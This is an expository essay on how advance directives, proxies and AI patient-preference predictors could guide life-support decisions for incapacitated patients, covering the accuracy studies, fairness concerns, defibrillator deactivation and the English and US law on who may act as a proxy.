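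The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In 1986, she argued that a proxy's decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so interests the patient no longer has should not control it. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people often overestimate how much illness or disability will harm their well-being. Margo may have refused treatment because she wrongly expected to be miserable.

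Other philosophers question whether Margo has lost as much as Dworkin assumed. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, such as family ties, even if they are too confused to act on those values. On this view, a proxy should help them do so.

Dworkin's example of the Witness gives limited support to his conclusion about Margo, because the Witness will recover and have to live with a transfusion he abhors, while Margo will never again hold the values behind her directive. Dworkin called the consequences of his view austere, and accepted that doctors might have humane reasons to treat a patient who pleads to live. Dresser's position has a drawback too, because nobody could then be sure of avoiding a long dementia by refusing treatment in advance.

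The dispute matters less for a permanently unconscious patient. She has no present enjoyment or wishes that could conflict with her directive, so a clear refusal is easier to follow. The difficulty returns if a brain test suggests she is aware.

Dworkin also held that precedent autonomy requires a past decision that the patient actually made with her present circumstances in mind. Many directives do not meet this condition. A guess based on her habits and character may help show what is good for her, but it does not have the authority of a decision she made. A vague directive therefore gives a machine less authority than a precise one, even on the theory most favorable to directives.

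### Preferences that change

Many directives refuse particular treatments, but patients often care more about the result. Fried and colleagues (2002) interviewed 226 seriously ill older people. Nearly all (98.7%) would accept a treatment with few burdens if it returned them to their current health. But 74.4% would refuse the same treatment if it left them with severe physical impairment, and 88.8% would refuse it if it left them with severe cognitive impairment. A form with only the question "Do you want a ventilator?" leaves out the likely result, which most of them would need to know to answer.

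Their answers also changed as they became more ill. In follow-up interviews, Fried and colleagues (2006) found that people who had lost some everyday abilities became more willing to accept treatment that would leave them disabled. This fits Dresser's point about adaptation. In a further analysis of 189 of these patients, Fried and colleagues (2007) found that the share who gave inconsistent answers over time ranged from about a third to a half, depending on the question.

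Preferences were more stable in other studies. In a review by Auriemma and colleagues (2014), 17 of 24 studies found that more than 70% of patients kept the same preferences. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among healthier older adults. A directive is therefore useful evidence of what a patient wants, but one she signed in good health ten years ago deserves less confidence than one she confirmed last month. Software could prompt her to review her directive after a new diagnosis or hospital stay.

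### From a document to an action

To follow a directive, a machine would have to complete four steps:

1. **Find it.** The system searches the hospital's records, other hospitals and any registry. If it finds nothing, it reports that and asks the family.
2. **Check that it is valid and current.** It confirms the patient's identity, looks for a later version or a revocation, and checks the signatures and witnesses that local law requires.
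3. **Decide whether it covers the situation.** It compares the conditions in the directive with the patient's diagnosis, her likely outcome and the proposed treatment.
4. **Turn it into an action.** It drafts an order, such as "do not intubate", and makes sure that the staff and devices treating her receive it.

Even the search for a directive often fails. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that clinicians frequently cannot open forms that patients completed elsewhere. Registries can help, as in Oregon, where emergency crews can check at any hour for a patient's Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST). A clinician signs this form after discussing treatment with a seriously ill patient or her proxy. It covers resuscitation and the general level of treatment, and because it is a medical order, a paramedic can act on it without interpreting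 a living will.

Where patients die often matches these orders. Fromme and colleagues (2014) found that 6.4% of Oregonians with an order for comfort care only died in hospital, compared with 44.2% of those with an order for full treatment. The orders may not have caused the whole difference, since people who choose comfort care may also have arranged to die at home. But care does not always follow the orders. Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 38% of patients hospitalized near the end of life with POLST forms limiting treatment received intensive care that conflicted with the form, though some patients or families may have changed their minds.

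HL7, an organization that sets standards for health data, has published formats for exchanging advance directives between computer systems. A standard can give "no resuscitation" the same code in every hospital, so software doesn't have to interpret a scanned page. But if a patient wrote a vague condition as a sentence, the receiving system gets the same vague sentence.

### "No machines if there is no hope"

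Suppose the woman wrote exactly that, but this time her heart never stops and she goes home after the bowel operation. Two months later, she arrives at the hospital with bacterial pneumonia, too confused to make decisions. She needs a ventilator, probably for about five days, while antibiotics clear the infection.

A program that matched "no machines" to "ventilator" would let her die of a treatable illness. A better program would also apply the condition about hope, but "hope" could mean hope of surviving, going home or living independently. The table gives invented forecasts for the day she arrives and for day 12, after her lungs have worsened and her kidneys have failed.

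| Hope of... | Day 1 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving | 85% | 30% |
| Going home | 75% | 10% |
| Living independently | 65% | 2% |

On day 1, she has a good chance of all three outcomes, so the clause does not apply whichever meaning is chosen, and doctors should start the ventilator. They can stop it later if her condition changes.

By day 12, whether she has refused the ventilator depends on what she meant by "no hope." She has refused it if she meant less than a 5% chance of living independently, but not if she meant less than a 5% chance of survival. If she meant no chance at all, the clause may never apply, because doctors can rarely rule out recovery completely. "Machines" is also unclear. She may have meant ventilators and dialysis, but probably not the pump that delivers her pain relief.

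If the patient never distinguished between the possible meanings of her directive, more computing power will not reveal which one she intended. The program can search her records for evidence of what she meant, and show her husband and doctors which meanings would change the decision. If it picks one meaning and reports only "directive applies", it has taken goal authority, and the staff may not notice.

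Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024) tested a related task by asking a language model to recommend treatment in simulated cases that included the patients' values. Reviewers gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. These scores are encouraging for a drafting tool, but reviewers can judge only whether a recommendation seems to fit what a patient wrote. A stronger test would use directives from people who still have capacity, because they could say what they meant.

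### Defibrillators that shock the dying

An automated external defibrillator, the kind found in airports, reads the heart rhythm through two pads and advises or delivers a shock if the rhythm warrants one. It does not check for a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. This is a sensible default when a stranger collapses, and a rescuer who knows of an order can leave the device switched off.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) in a patient's chest delivers shocks without anyone approving each one. It can keep her alive for years, but when she is dying of something else, its shocks may only cause pain. Doctors can turn off the shocks without surgery.

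In a 2004 study, Goldstein and colleagues questioned the next of kin of 100 people who had died with implanted defibrillators (ICDs). Doctors had discussed turning off the device in only 27 cases, according to Relias Media's *When should you deactivate implanted cardiac devices?*. *The incidence and impact of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks* (Stoevelaar, Brinkman-Stoppelenburg and colleagues, 2018) reports that 27% of the patients received shocks in their last month and 8% in their last minutes. One relative described shocks every 20 minutes. Goldstein recalled in Relias Media's *Who decides when to turn off lifesaving devices?* that some patients who seemed unconscious grimaced when shocked.

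ICD logs provide a record that doesn't depend on relatives' memories, which may be wrong. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014) examined 130 ICDs in Sweden, where removal after death is mandatory. Gerstenfeld reports in *Are Implanted Defibrillator Therapies Deactivated at End of Life?* that 52% of the patients had DNR orders, and that half of those patients still had shock therapy turned on an hour before death. Six patients with DNR orders received an average of 5.6 shocks each during repeated episodes of dangerous heart rhythms.

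Of the 97 patients with usable data, 32% received a shock in their last 24 hours. That is probably higher than the rate for ICD patients in general, because most of this group had received their devices after a dangerous rhythm or cardiac arrest. In the studies from 2004 onward that Stoevelaar and colleagues reviewed, the share ranged from 3% to 32%.

Some of these patients may have wanted the ICD left on. A person can refuse chest compressions and a breathing tube but still want a quick shock for a treatable rhythm. But in many cases nobody seems to have asked. Gerstenfeld points out that the specialists who implant ICDs are often not involved in end-of-life care, while the doctors who provide that care may not know that the patient has one. Patients may not know that they can have the shocks turned off.

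Practice improved after European and American heart rhythm societies published advice in 2010. *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life* (al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,606 deaths at a Dutch hospital. Staff had turned off the defibrillator's shocks before death in 7% of the patients who died in 2006 and 59% of those who died in 2022. Nearly all of the increase came before 2015. Over the whole period the share was 42%, and a third of those deactivations happened on the last day of life.

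The share should be below 100%, because nobody can prepare for a sudden death. But even excluding deaths that were sudden or had no known cause, the figures give only about 50%. Doctors also missed some obvious opportunities to ask. 11% of the patients had an operation to replace the device in their last year of life.

A hospital could program its records system to alert staff when a patient has both a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order and an active implanted defibrillator. The alert should prompt staff to talk with the patient or proxy. The system should not turn off the defibrillator's shocks automatically, because the DNR order may not have been meant to cover them.

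### Help with writing a directive

AI may be more useful before the patient loses capacity, while she can still explain what she means. Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* that a deliberate statement respects autonomy better than even a very accurate prediction of what someone would want. They call for more investment in tools that help people plan.

In *PreCare* (2025), Hsu, Chou and colleagues describe a Taiwanese website of the same name, which they built after watching hospital teams advise patients. The first of its three AI assistants interviews users about their values, the second answers medical questions from material that physicians have checked, and the third reviews the consequences of each choice. To explain why the interview matters, a social worker told the researchers about a patient who had sat silently through a consultation and chosen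 every treatment, to the family's surprise. Further questions showed that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient signed a new directive.

The researchers asked 12 people to try the site with and without the assistants. Users wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without them, and 11 of the 12 preferred having them. Users also reported more confidence in their decisions with the assistants, but one felt less confident after realizing how little they had understood, and another felt rushed into answering. The study did not compare the assistants with a human team or test whether the resulting directives were clearer to doctors.

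These tools can also change what people choose. One user had been likely to accept all treatments, but decided to refuse all of them after learning from PreCare that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds. That choice may be better informed, but it may also be too broad, because poor odds for resuscitation are no reason to refuse a ventilator for a treatable pneumonia. A good tool would ask the user about that case before saving the refusal. It could also ask the woman in the example what she hopes for, and record her answer beside the clause.

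Sim and colleagues tested a more ambitious idea in Singapore, a prototype called ACPAgent that used a language model to act as a person's proxy. Fifteen people aged 40 and over entered their values and then considered five scenarios, such as incurable cancer or long-term dependency. For each scenario, they said whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the agent's recommendation. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the session.

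The participants accepted 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations (87%), but in 9 of those 65 cases the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. The agent matched people's own first choices in only 56 cases (75%). The people who switched may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or they may simply have deferred to a fluent explanation.

An unconscious patient could do neither. If the participants' first choices reflected what they wanted, the agent would have been wrong 19 times. In 13 of those cases it recommended resuscitation for someone who had refused it, and in the other 6 it recommended letting someone die who had asked to be resuscitated.

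## Can a model predict what a patient would want better than the family can?

So far, models have predicted people's answers to treatment questions about as accurately as relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and the relatives answered different questions about different people. Ethicists first proposed such models in 2007, but Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that none had entered clinical practice 18 years later.

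A prediction would matter most if the woman in the coma, like most patients, had left no usable directive, because her husband would then have to work out what she would have chosen.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test how well a proxy, such as a spouse, can predict a patient's wishes while the patient can still answer. They describe an imaginary illness and a treatment, ask the patient what she would want, ask the proxy to predict her answer, and count how often the two match. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies chosen by the patients were no more accurate than other next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

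A score of 68% may reflect very little knowledge of the patient. If 68 out of 100 patients would refuse a feeding tube, a stranger who always predicts refusal will be right 68 times. The score also averages easy and hard questions. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, found that relatives predicted better in extreme scenarios. Talking about these decisions may mainly make relatives more confident. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that such discussions seem to reduce the number of proxies who answer "don't know" without reliably making their answers more accurate.

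Some errors come from the proxy's own values. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly 6,000 people read about unconscious 85-year-olds with a sudden, severe illness. Respondents supported life-sustaining treatment 39.8% of the time for patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of the time for patients with dementia. Even when patients had requested treatment in a directive, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it for those with dementia. People who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

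These respondents were not deciding for a real relative, and the cases did not give the patient's chance of survival, which could reasonably change the decision. But *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, an earlier survey by some of the same researchers (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues), similarly found that people tended to choose what they would want for themselves when the patient's wishes were unclear. A model has no wishes of its own to project, but it could learn the same bias if developers trained it on proxies' decisions.

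Deciding is also hard on the proxy. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* summarizes a review of 40 studies, which found that at least a third of proxies suffered stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Knowing which treatment fitted the patient's wishes was the most common source of relief. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes two programs that tried to help families in other ways. One offered emotional support and frequent meetings, and it improved families' ratings of communication but did not reduce their burden. The other may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A predictor might do better if families trusted it, though a percentage may comfort a proxy less than remembering something the patient said.

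### Predicting from people like her

The idea of using population data goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers who reviewed proxies' accuracy. Annette Rid and David Wendler made it a formal proposal in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the design works roughly like this:

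1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations.
2. A statistical model learns how these characteristics relate to the answers.
3. When a patient loses capacity, staff enter her characteristics and the decision she faces.
4. The model estimates the probability that she would accept or refuse the treatment.

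A simple version could add up a score for each patient. In an invented model for refusing long-term ventilation, everyone starts with 0.4 points. Being over 65 adds 0.5, having watched a relative die on a ventilator adds 0.4, and believing that life must always be prolonged subtracts 0.9. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the total into a probability. If the woman is over 65 and watched a relative die on a ventilator, her score is 1.3 and the probability that she would refuse is 79%. If she also believes that life must always be prolonged, the probability falls to 60%.

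The 79% means about 79 in 100 people with her characteristics would refuse the ventilator and 21 would want it, but the model cannot identify which group she belongs to.

### Predicting from her own words

Critics objected that a decision based on a patient's age and religion does not rest on anything she herself valued. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a second design, known as the P4. Rid and Wendler are among the co-authors. It would work as follows:

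1. Ideally while she still has capacity, the patient chooses which records the system may use, such as emails, health records, questionnaires or an interview about her values.
2. Engineers take a general language model and train it further on those records, which is called fine-tuning.
3. After she loses capacity, staff describe her condition and the options to the model.
4. The model writes what she would probably choose, and her husband and doctors consider this along with what they know.

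Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gives to each word (or part of a word) the patient wrote, given the words before it. As this total falls, the model's writing becomes more like hers, but the formula doesn't measure whether the model predicts her medical choices correctly. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, stresses that writing like a patient is a different task from choosing treatment as she would.

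The P4 is still mostly a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a social survey about 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

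The 85% is relative to how often participants repeated their own answers, which was about 81% of the time, so the simulations matched about 69% of the answers. The survey was mostly about social and political views. Marchegiani adds that the researchers, instead of fine-tuning the model, put each interview directly into its prompt, which probably made the task easier.

### What the medical tests found

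In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built what they call the first proof of concept of a population predictor that uses machine learning. In two other studies, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, some of a patient's choices and asked it to predict others. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used choices about cancer treatment, and *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used choices between donor kidneys. The table also includes the proxy agent that Sim and colleagues tested in Singapore.

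| Test | Data | Task | Accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | Survey of 1,811 Swiss adults | Predict treatment preferences | Up to 70.6% | Published figures for proxies |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | Predict 20 choices after seeing 28 | 70.5% | Published figures for proxies |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | Predict one choice after seeing five | 80.0% | GPT-4 with fewer earlier choices |
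| Sim and colleagues | 15 adults | Predict resuscitation choices in five scenarios | 75% | No one else |

All four tests used hypothetical questions, and none compared a prediction with a real patient's choice about their own care. The participants' relatives did not answer the same questions, so the gap between 70.6% and 68% does not show that the Swiss model predicts better than a spouse. Earp and colleagues call that model "P4-like", but it was trained on a population survey, so it is better evidence for Rid and Wendler's design than for the P4.

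The results with synthetic patients need care because, in the kidney study, a formula fitted to real patients' answers generated the choices. In a simple formula of this kind, each option gets a value U based on its features and on what the patient cares about, and the patient picks option A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)). If A is better by 1 point, the patient picks it 73% of the time, so no predictor can be right more often than that on such questions. The limit rises to 95% if A is better by 3 points. This helps explain why GPT-4 did better on cancer questions where the options differed clearly. Real patients' choices may be less orderly than the formula's, and the hardest decisions in intensive care are often between options that are close in value.

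More information about the person helped in both studies. In the cancer study, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then leveled off. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests that general language models may be poorly suited to learning from such examples. The researchers gave language models 20 of each respondent's decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models barely improved at predicting the rest, while a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4% accuracy. These moral choices about strangers are weak evidence of what people want for themselves, but the results show that a simpler program can find patterns that a language model misses.

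In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues had reviewers rate a language model's advice, so the study has no accuracy figure for the table.

To get closer to real choices, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity. For instance, researchers could ask patients the day before major heart surgery what they would want, then have a model and a relative each predict the answers from older information. Some patients will need intensive care afterwards, and those who recover can say whether they agree with what their doctors decided. This would still leave some doubt, because the illness may have changed their views and the patients who die cannot answer.

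A model could pass such a test and still be of little use in a hospital. Ferrario and colleagues blame the lack of adoption on designs that, like advance directives, give a few broad preferences for every situation. On the fourth day of the woman's coma, her doctors need to know whether she would accept ten more days on the ventilator for a small chance of going home. A prediction that she "would refuse life support" is not specific enough to tell them, and they may have to ask again after the next brain scan.

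### A choice without a reason

The ethicists Starke and Jox, who helped to build the Swiss model, argue that respecting a patient means understanding and applying her own reasoning, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' low accuracy suggests they seldom do this either. They also argue that knowing what a patient would choose is useful even without knowing why. For example, if a family knows that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, they can respect that choice without learning his reasons.

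A P4 might also offer reasons that people can check. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a man, saddened that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. Such a citation helps only if the email exists and staff can find it. According to Marchegiani, no reliable method can trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular document, and a language model can invent a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

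There is also disagreement about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say that it should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drug she needs, but they see no reason to act on that fear once she is unconscious. That seems humane, but a model that discounted patients' fears would score worse on the usual tests, which count a prediction as correct when it matches what people say they would choose. Its developers would also have to decide which refusals express a patient's values and which express only fear, and that comes close to goal authority.

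### Predicting or retrieving

People do not write emails and posts as evidence for a future medical decision. Many show a flattering version of themselves online, and an algorithm suggested some of what they look at. Earp and colleagues respond that a P4 could use interviews and health records instead of social media, and that people also feel pressure to sound devoted or religious when they discuss their care face to face. Both points are fair, but a patient can correct a directive before signing it, while she may never see what a model has inferred from her messages.

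Marchegiani's objection would hold even if every message were sincere. If the patient's records contain clear evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors should read it, and the P4 is unnecessary. If the records don't contain such evidence, the P4 relies on patterns from its general training and still gives a confident answer, which is worse than unhelpful.

In her example, a car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralyzed people is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept this from her family for fear of being judged. A fine-tuned model would probably predict that she wants to stay on life support, because she had expressed the church's view more often than her doubts.

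Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search Alice's records by meaning and show her exact words, sorted into statements for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link. Her family could then see that her doubts were recent and that she had shared them only with a friend.

This design is better when a patient has said something relevant, but it still involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's sample output, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears as evidence against life support, although agreeing to donate organs after death is weak evidence of when treatment should stop. Showing private messages in full could also reveal an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

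The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which a patient may never have mentioned ventilators but made dozens of smaller choices that together suggest how much risk or dependence she would accept. Each choice is weak evidence that her husband might overlook, but statistical models are good at combining weak evidence. No one has tested whether this works for life support, so such a predictor should at least report when it has found nothing relevant and is relying on population patterns.

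### Who bears the errors

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some groups. If a model is right 75% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 50% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 70%. That looks slightly better than relatives' accuracy, but for one patient in five the model does no better than chance.

Medical records can cause such gaps. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. The difference partly reflects what patients want and partly mistrust and poor communication, and a model trained on the orders cannot separate these causes. Making the model recommend the orders at the same rate for every group would erase real differences in values along with the bias. The orders are also a poor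 guide to what individuals want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

A personal model avoids some of these problems but needs enough material about the person. If the person has written little, the model has to rely on its general training, and different models have different tendencies. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four language models on a cancer case and a heart case. Their default recommendations ranged from 2.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. When researchers added a statement of the patient's values, the recommendations agreed with its direction between 62.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The study used only two cases, but a patient's treatment should not depend on which company's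 model her hospital has bought.

Ahmad also points out that the two possible errors are not equally serious. Wrongly withholding resuscitation is usually final, while doctors can later stop a treatment that the patient did not want. Developers can build this into the model by treating wrongly withholding a treatment as k times as bad as wrongly giving it. The model should then recommend withholding only when the probability that the patient would refuse is above k/(k + 1).

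With k = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the woman whose probability of refusing was 79% would get the ventilator. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, and she would not. Developers cannot determine the right k from the data. If they set one value for everyone, they decide on each patient's behalf how bad each error is, though for a patient who fears years of dependence more than death, giving the treatment may be the worse error.

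### What families and clinicians fear

A husband who disagrees with a computer's prediction may feel he has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the P4, unless the patient had wanted it used, and that people would remain responsible for the decision. They also see a benefit in disagreement, which might lead a son to notice that he is thinking about his own grief or about money. An anonymous reviewer of their paper still called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box", because even an optional tool could make families feel obliged to use it. In response, Earp and colleagues propose starting with small studies that measure this pressure.

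At present levels of accuracy, the husband would have little reason to defer to a model. Suppose he is right 68% of the time and the model 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree on 57% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 83% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right 52% of the time and the husband 48%. The model would therefore be useful mainly as support for a judgment he had already reached. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

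The strongest institutional opposition comes from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society of anesthesia and intensive care. *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the committee's position on a 2024 proposal by Brender, Smith and Block for patients who left no directive and whose wishes nobody can reliably report. AI would search recordings of these patients' earlier conversations with doctors for stated preferences, or build a "social portrait" from their purchases and social media.

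The committee argues that health systems cannot guarantee the security of such recordings, and that patients who know about them may speak less freely. A transcript also loses tone and pauses, and a program might overlook one clear request because it differs from everything else the patient said. Doctors already have little time and training for these conversations and might leave them to the program. The committee concludes that the proposal "should be rejected in its current form" but calls this view provisional.

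The committee's objection that people's preferences change applies equally to directives and to relatives' memories. The committee also fears that an AI portrait could contradict the family at a painful time, but the proposal is for patients whose families cannot give a reliable account. Its concern about conversations is more serious, because a doctor who expects a program to find the answer later has less reason to ask while the patient can still reply. These objections don't rule out a population predictor, or an interview that a patient has chosen to give for this purpose.

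### Consenting to a predictor in advance

In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose that people decide in advance whether a predictor may guide their care. While she has capacity, a patient would formally agree to the use of a P4 and check that its answers match her values, creating what they call a P4-assisted living will. Other ethicists have suggested a simpler version, in which the model drafts a directive and the patient corrects and signs it.

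The woman could do this in the weeks before her operation. She might say what she would want in ten situations, then see the program's predictions and correct them. The program should record her answers before showing its predictions, because some people in Sim and colleagues' study accepted advice that was the opposite of what they had just chosen. If it gets eight of the ten right, she can decide whether that is good enough and limit its use, for example to decisions about dialysis.

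Such consent would answer much of the objection that nobody asked the patient, but she would be agreeing to answers she has not seen. Ten good predictions are weak evidence that the model will be right about an eleventh situation that neither she nor the developers thought of. Companies also replace their models often, and a new version may answer differently from the one she tested, so her consent should specify the version and what happens if it is no longer available. A signed draft avoids this problem because the words are hers once she approves them, although it will cover fewer situations.

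### Patients nobody knows

Some patients have neither a directive nor anyone who knows them, so doctors or a court-appointed stranger must decide what is in the patient's best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster. The objection that population data are impersonal is weaker here, because best-interests decisions already rely on general ideas about what is good for a patient. Weissglass and colleagues call this use a relatively uncontroversial "safe harbour" in which developers could improve the technology.

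Suppose an ambulance brings in an unidentified man of about 80, and after two weeks his doctors expect him never to regain awareness. If a good survey shows that 90% of people his age would refuse a ventilator in that condition, that is better evidence than one doctor's intuition about what old people want. The doctors would consider the survey alongside his prognosis and any signs of pain, without claiming to know what he would have chosen.

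Popular preferences can still be a poor guide to someone's interests. If Dresser is right that people misjudge life with a disability, a survey could count against treating patients who would have adapted well. A man without relatives also has nobody to point out that he belonged to the other 10%. Earp and colleagues agree that patients without relatives need extra safeguards. Using predictions for these patients first may be less controversial, but it would test the technology on the people least able to challenge it.

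### Would accuracy be enough?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A more accurate model improves the answer to the factual question, but it cannot establish the moral claim.

Before the operation, the surgeon would have to ask the woman for consent even if software could predict with 99% accuracy that she would sign the form. The bioethicist Annoni argues that autonomy depends on acts of self-determination such as giving consent, so correctly guessing what she would have done does not respect her autonomy in the same way as asking her.

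When a patient is in a coma, nobody can ask her what she wants, and her husband's view, like a model's prediction, is partly a guess. Accuracy then matters much more than it would if she could answer. If careful trials showed that a model correctly predicted the wishes of patients like her 90% of the time and husbands did so 68% of the time, doctors who ignored the model would be knowingly accepting more mistakes, and her husband would have good reason to want to see its prediction.

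Patients may have reasons besides accuracy for choosing a proxy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to decide for them. In *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, the pooled share who wanted this was 54% across four studies, or 71% without one study that reported 2%. Both estimates are very uncertain. Some of these patients may overestimate how well their relatives know their wishes. Others may accept the risk of a mistake because they trust the person, or because they want their family to make a choice it can live with.

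If the woman felt that way, a model that overruled her husband could correctly predict her choice about the ventilator and still go against her wishes about who should decide. A model's accuracy gives doctors a reason to consult it, but its authority over her treatment would have to come from her consent or the law.

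## What does the law let a machine decide, and who answers for harm?

The law allows automatic devices to adjust an unconscious patient's treatment and software to advise the people who decide for her, but it does not allow a machine to be her proxy. If a device injures her, she has to bring her claim against a clinician, a hospital or a manufacturer, because nobody can sue a machine.

### Could a machine be a proxy?

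In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets an adult give someone a lasting power of attorney, which can cover medical decisions once the adult lacks capacity. For those decisions, the attorney must be "an individual who has reached 18". A trust corporation may serve only for property and money. Since even a company cannot be an attorney for medical decisions, a court is very unlikely to read "individual" as including software.

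The Act also gives the woman's husband less power than he would have in most American states. Unless she had appointed him, he could not consent to or refuse her treatment. Her doctors would decide what was in her best interests after considering her wishes, values and beliefs and, if practicable, consulting him. An attorney she had appointed could refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly said so, and a court-appointed deputy could never refuse it.

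A valid advance decision that covers the proposed treatment has the same effect as a refusal by a patient who has capacity now. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, be signed by the patient in front of a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. "No machines if there is no hope" lacks that statement, so it would not bind her doctors, but they would still have to consider it as evidence of her wishes. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that such mistakes can lead a court to override views that seem clear and strongly held.

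American states write their own laws, often based on model acts. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* defines a health-care agent as "an individual appointed under a power of attorney for health care", and an individual as "an adult or emancipated minor". The relatives and friends who may decide when a patient has named nobody must also be adults. Delaware adopted the act first and Utah second, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). Unlike the English Act, the uniform act accepts spoken instructions and requires no special statement about risk to life, so a proxy would have to follow the patient's instruction about machines as well as he could interpret it.

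The uniform act is less strict about guardians. A guardian is a "person" whom a court appoints, and "person" includes businesses, agencies and other legal entities. Software is none of these, but where state guardianship law permits, an organization could become her guardian and in practice let software make its decisions. The organization would remain responsible for those decisions.

A proxy should act as a check on health professionals, according to the uniform act's commentary, and this is a good reason to keep the role for humans. The commentary rejects letting doctors choose the proxy because they could pick someone who shares their views. A predictor that the hospital bought and configured would raise the same problem. Nolo, a legal publisher, lists state rules that bar many operators and employees of care facilities from serving as agents, with exceptions for relatives.

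Recent bills on AI's legal status would make the exclusion more explicit. Missouri's *HB 1769* would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood", and had passed out of a House committee by March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that both chambers of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill excluding AI from the definition of "natural person". These bills are general and mostly motivated by concerns about liability. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes fears that companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility.

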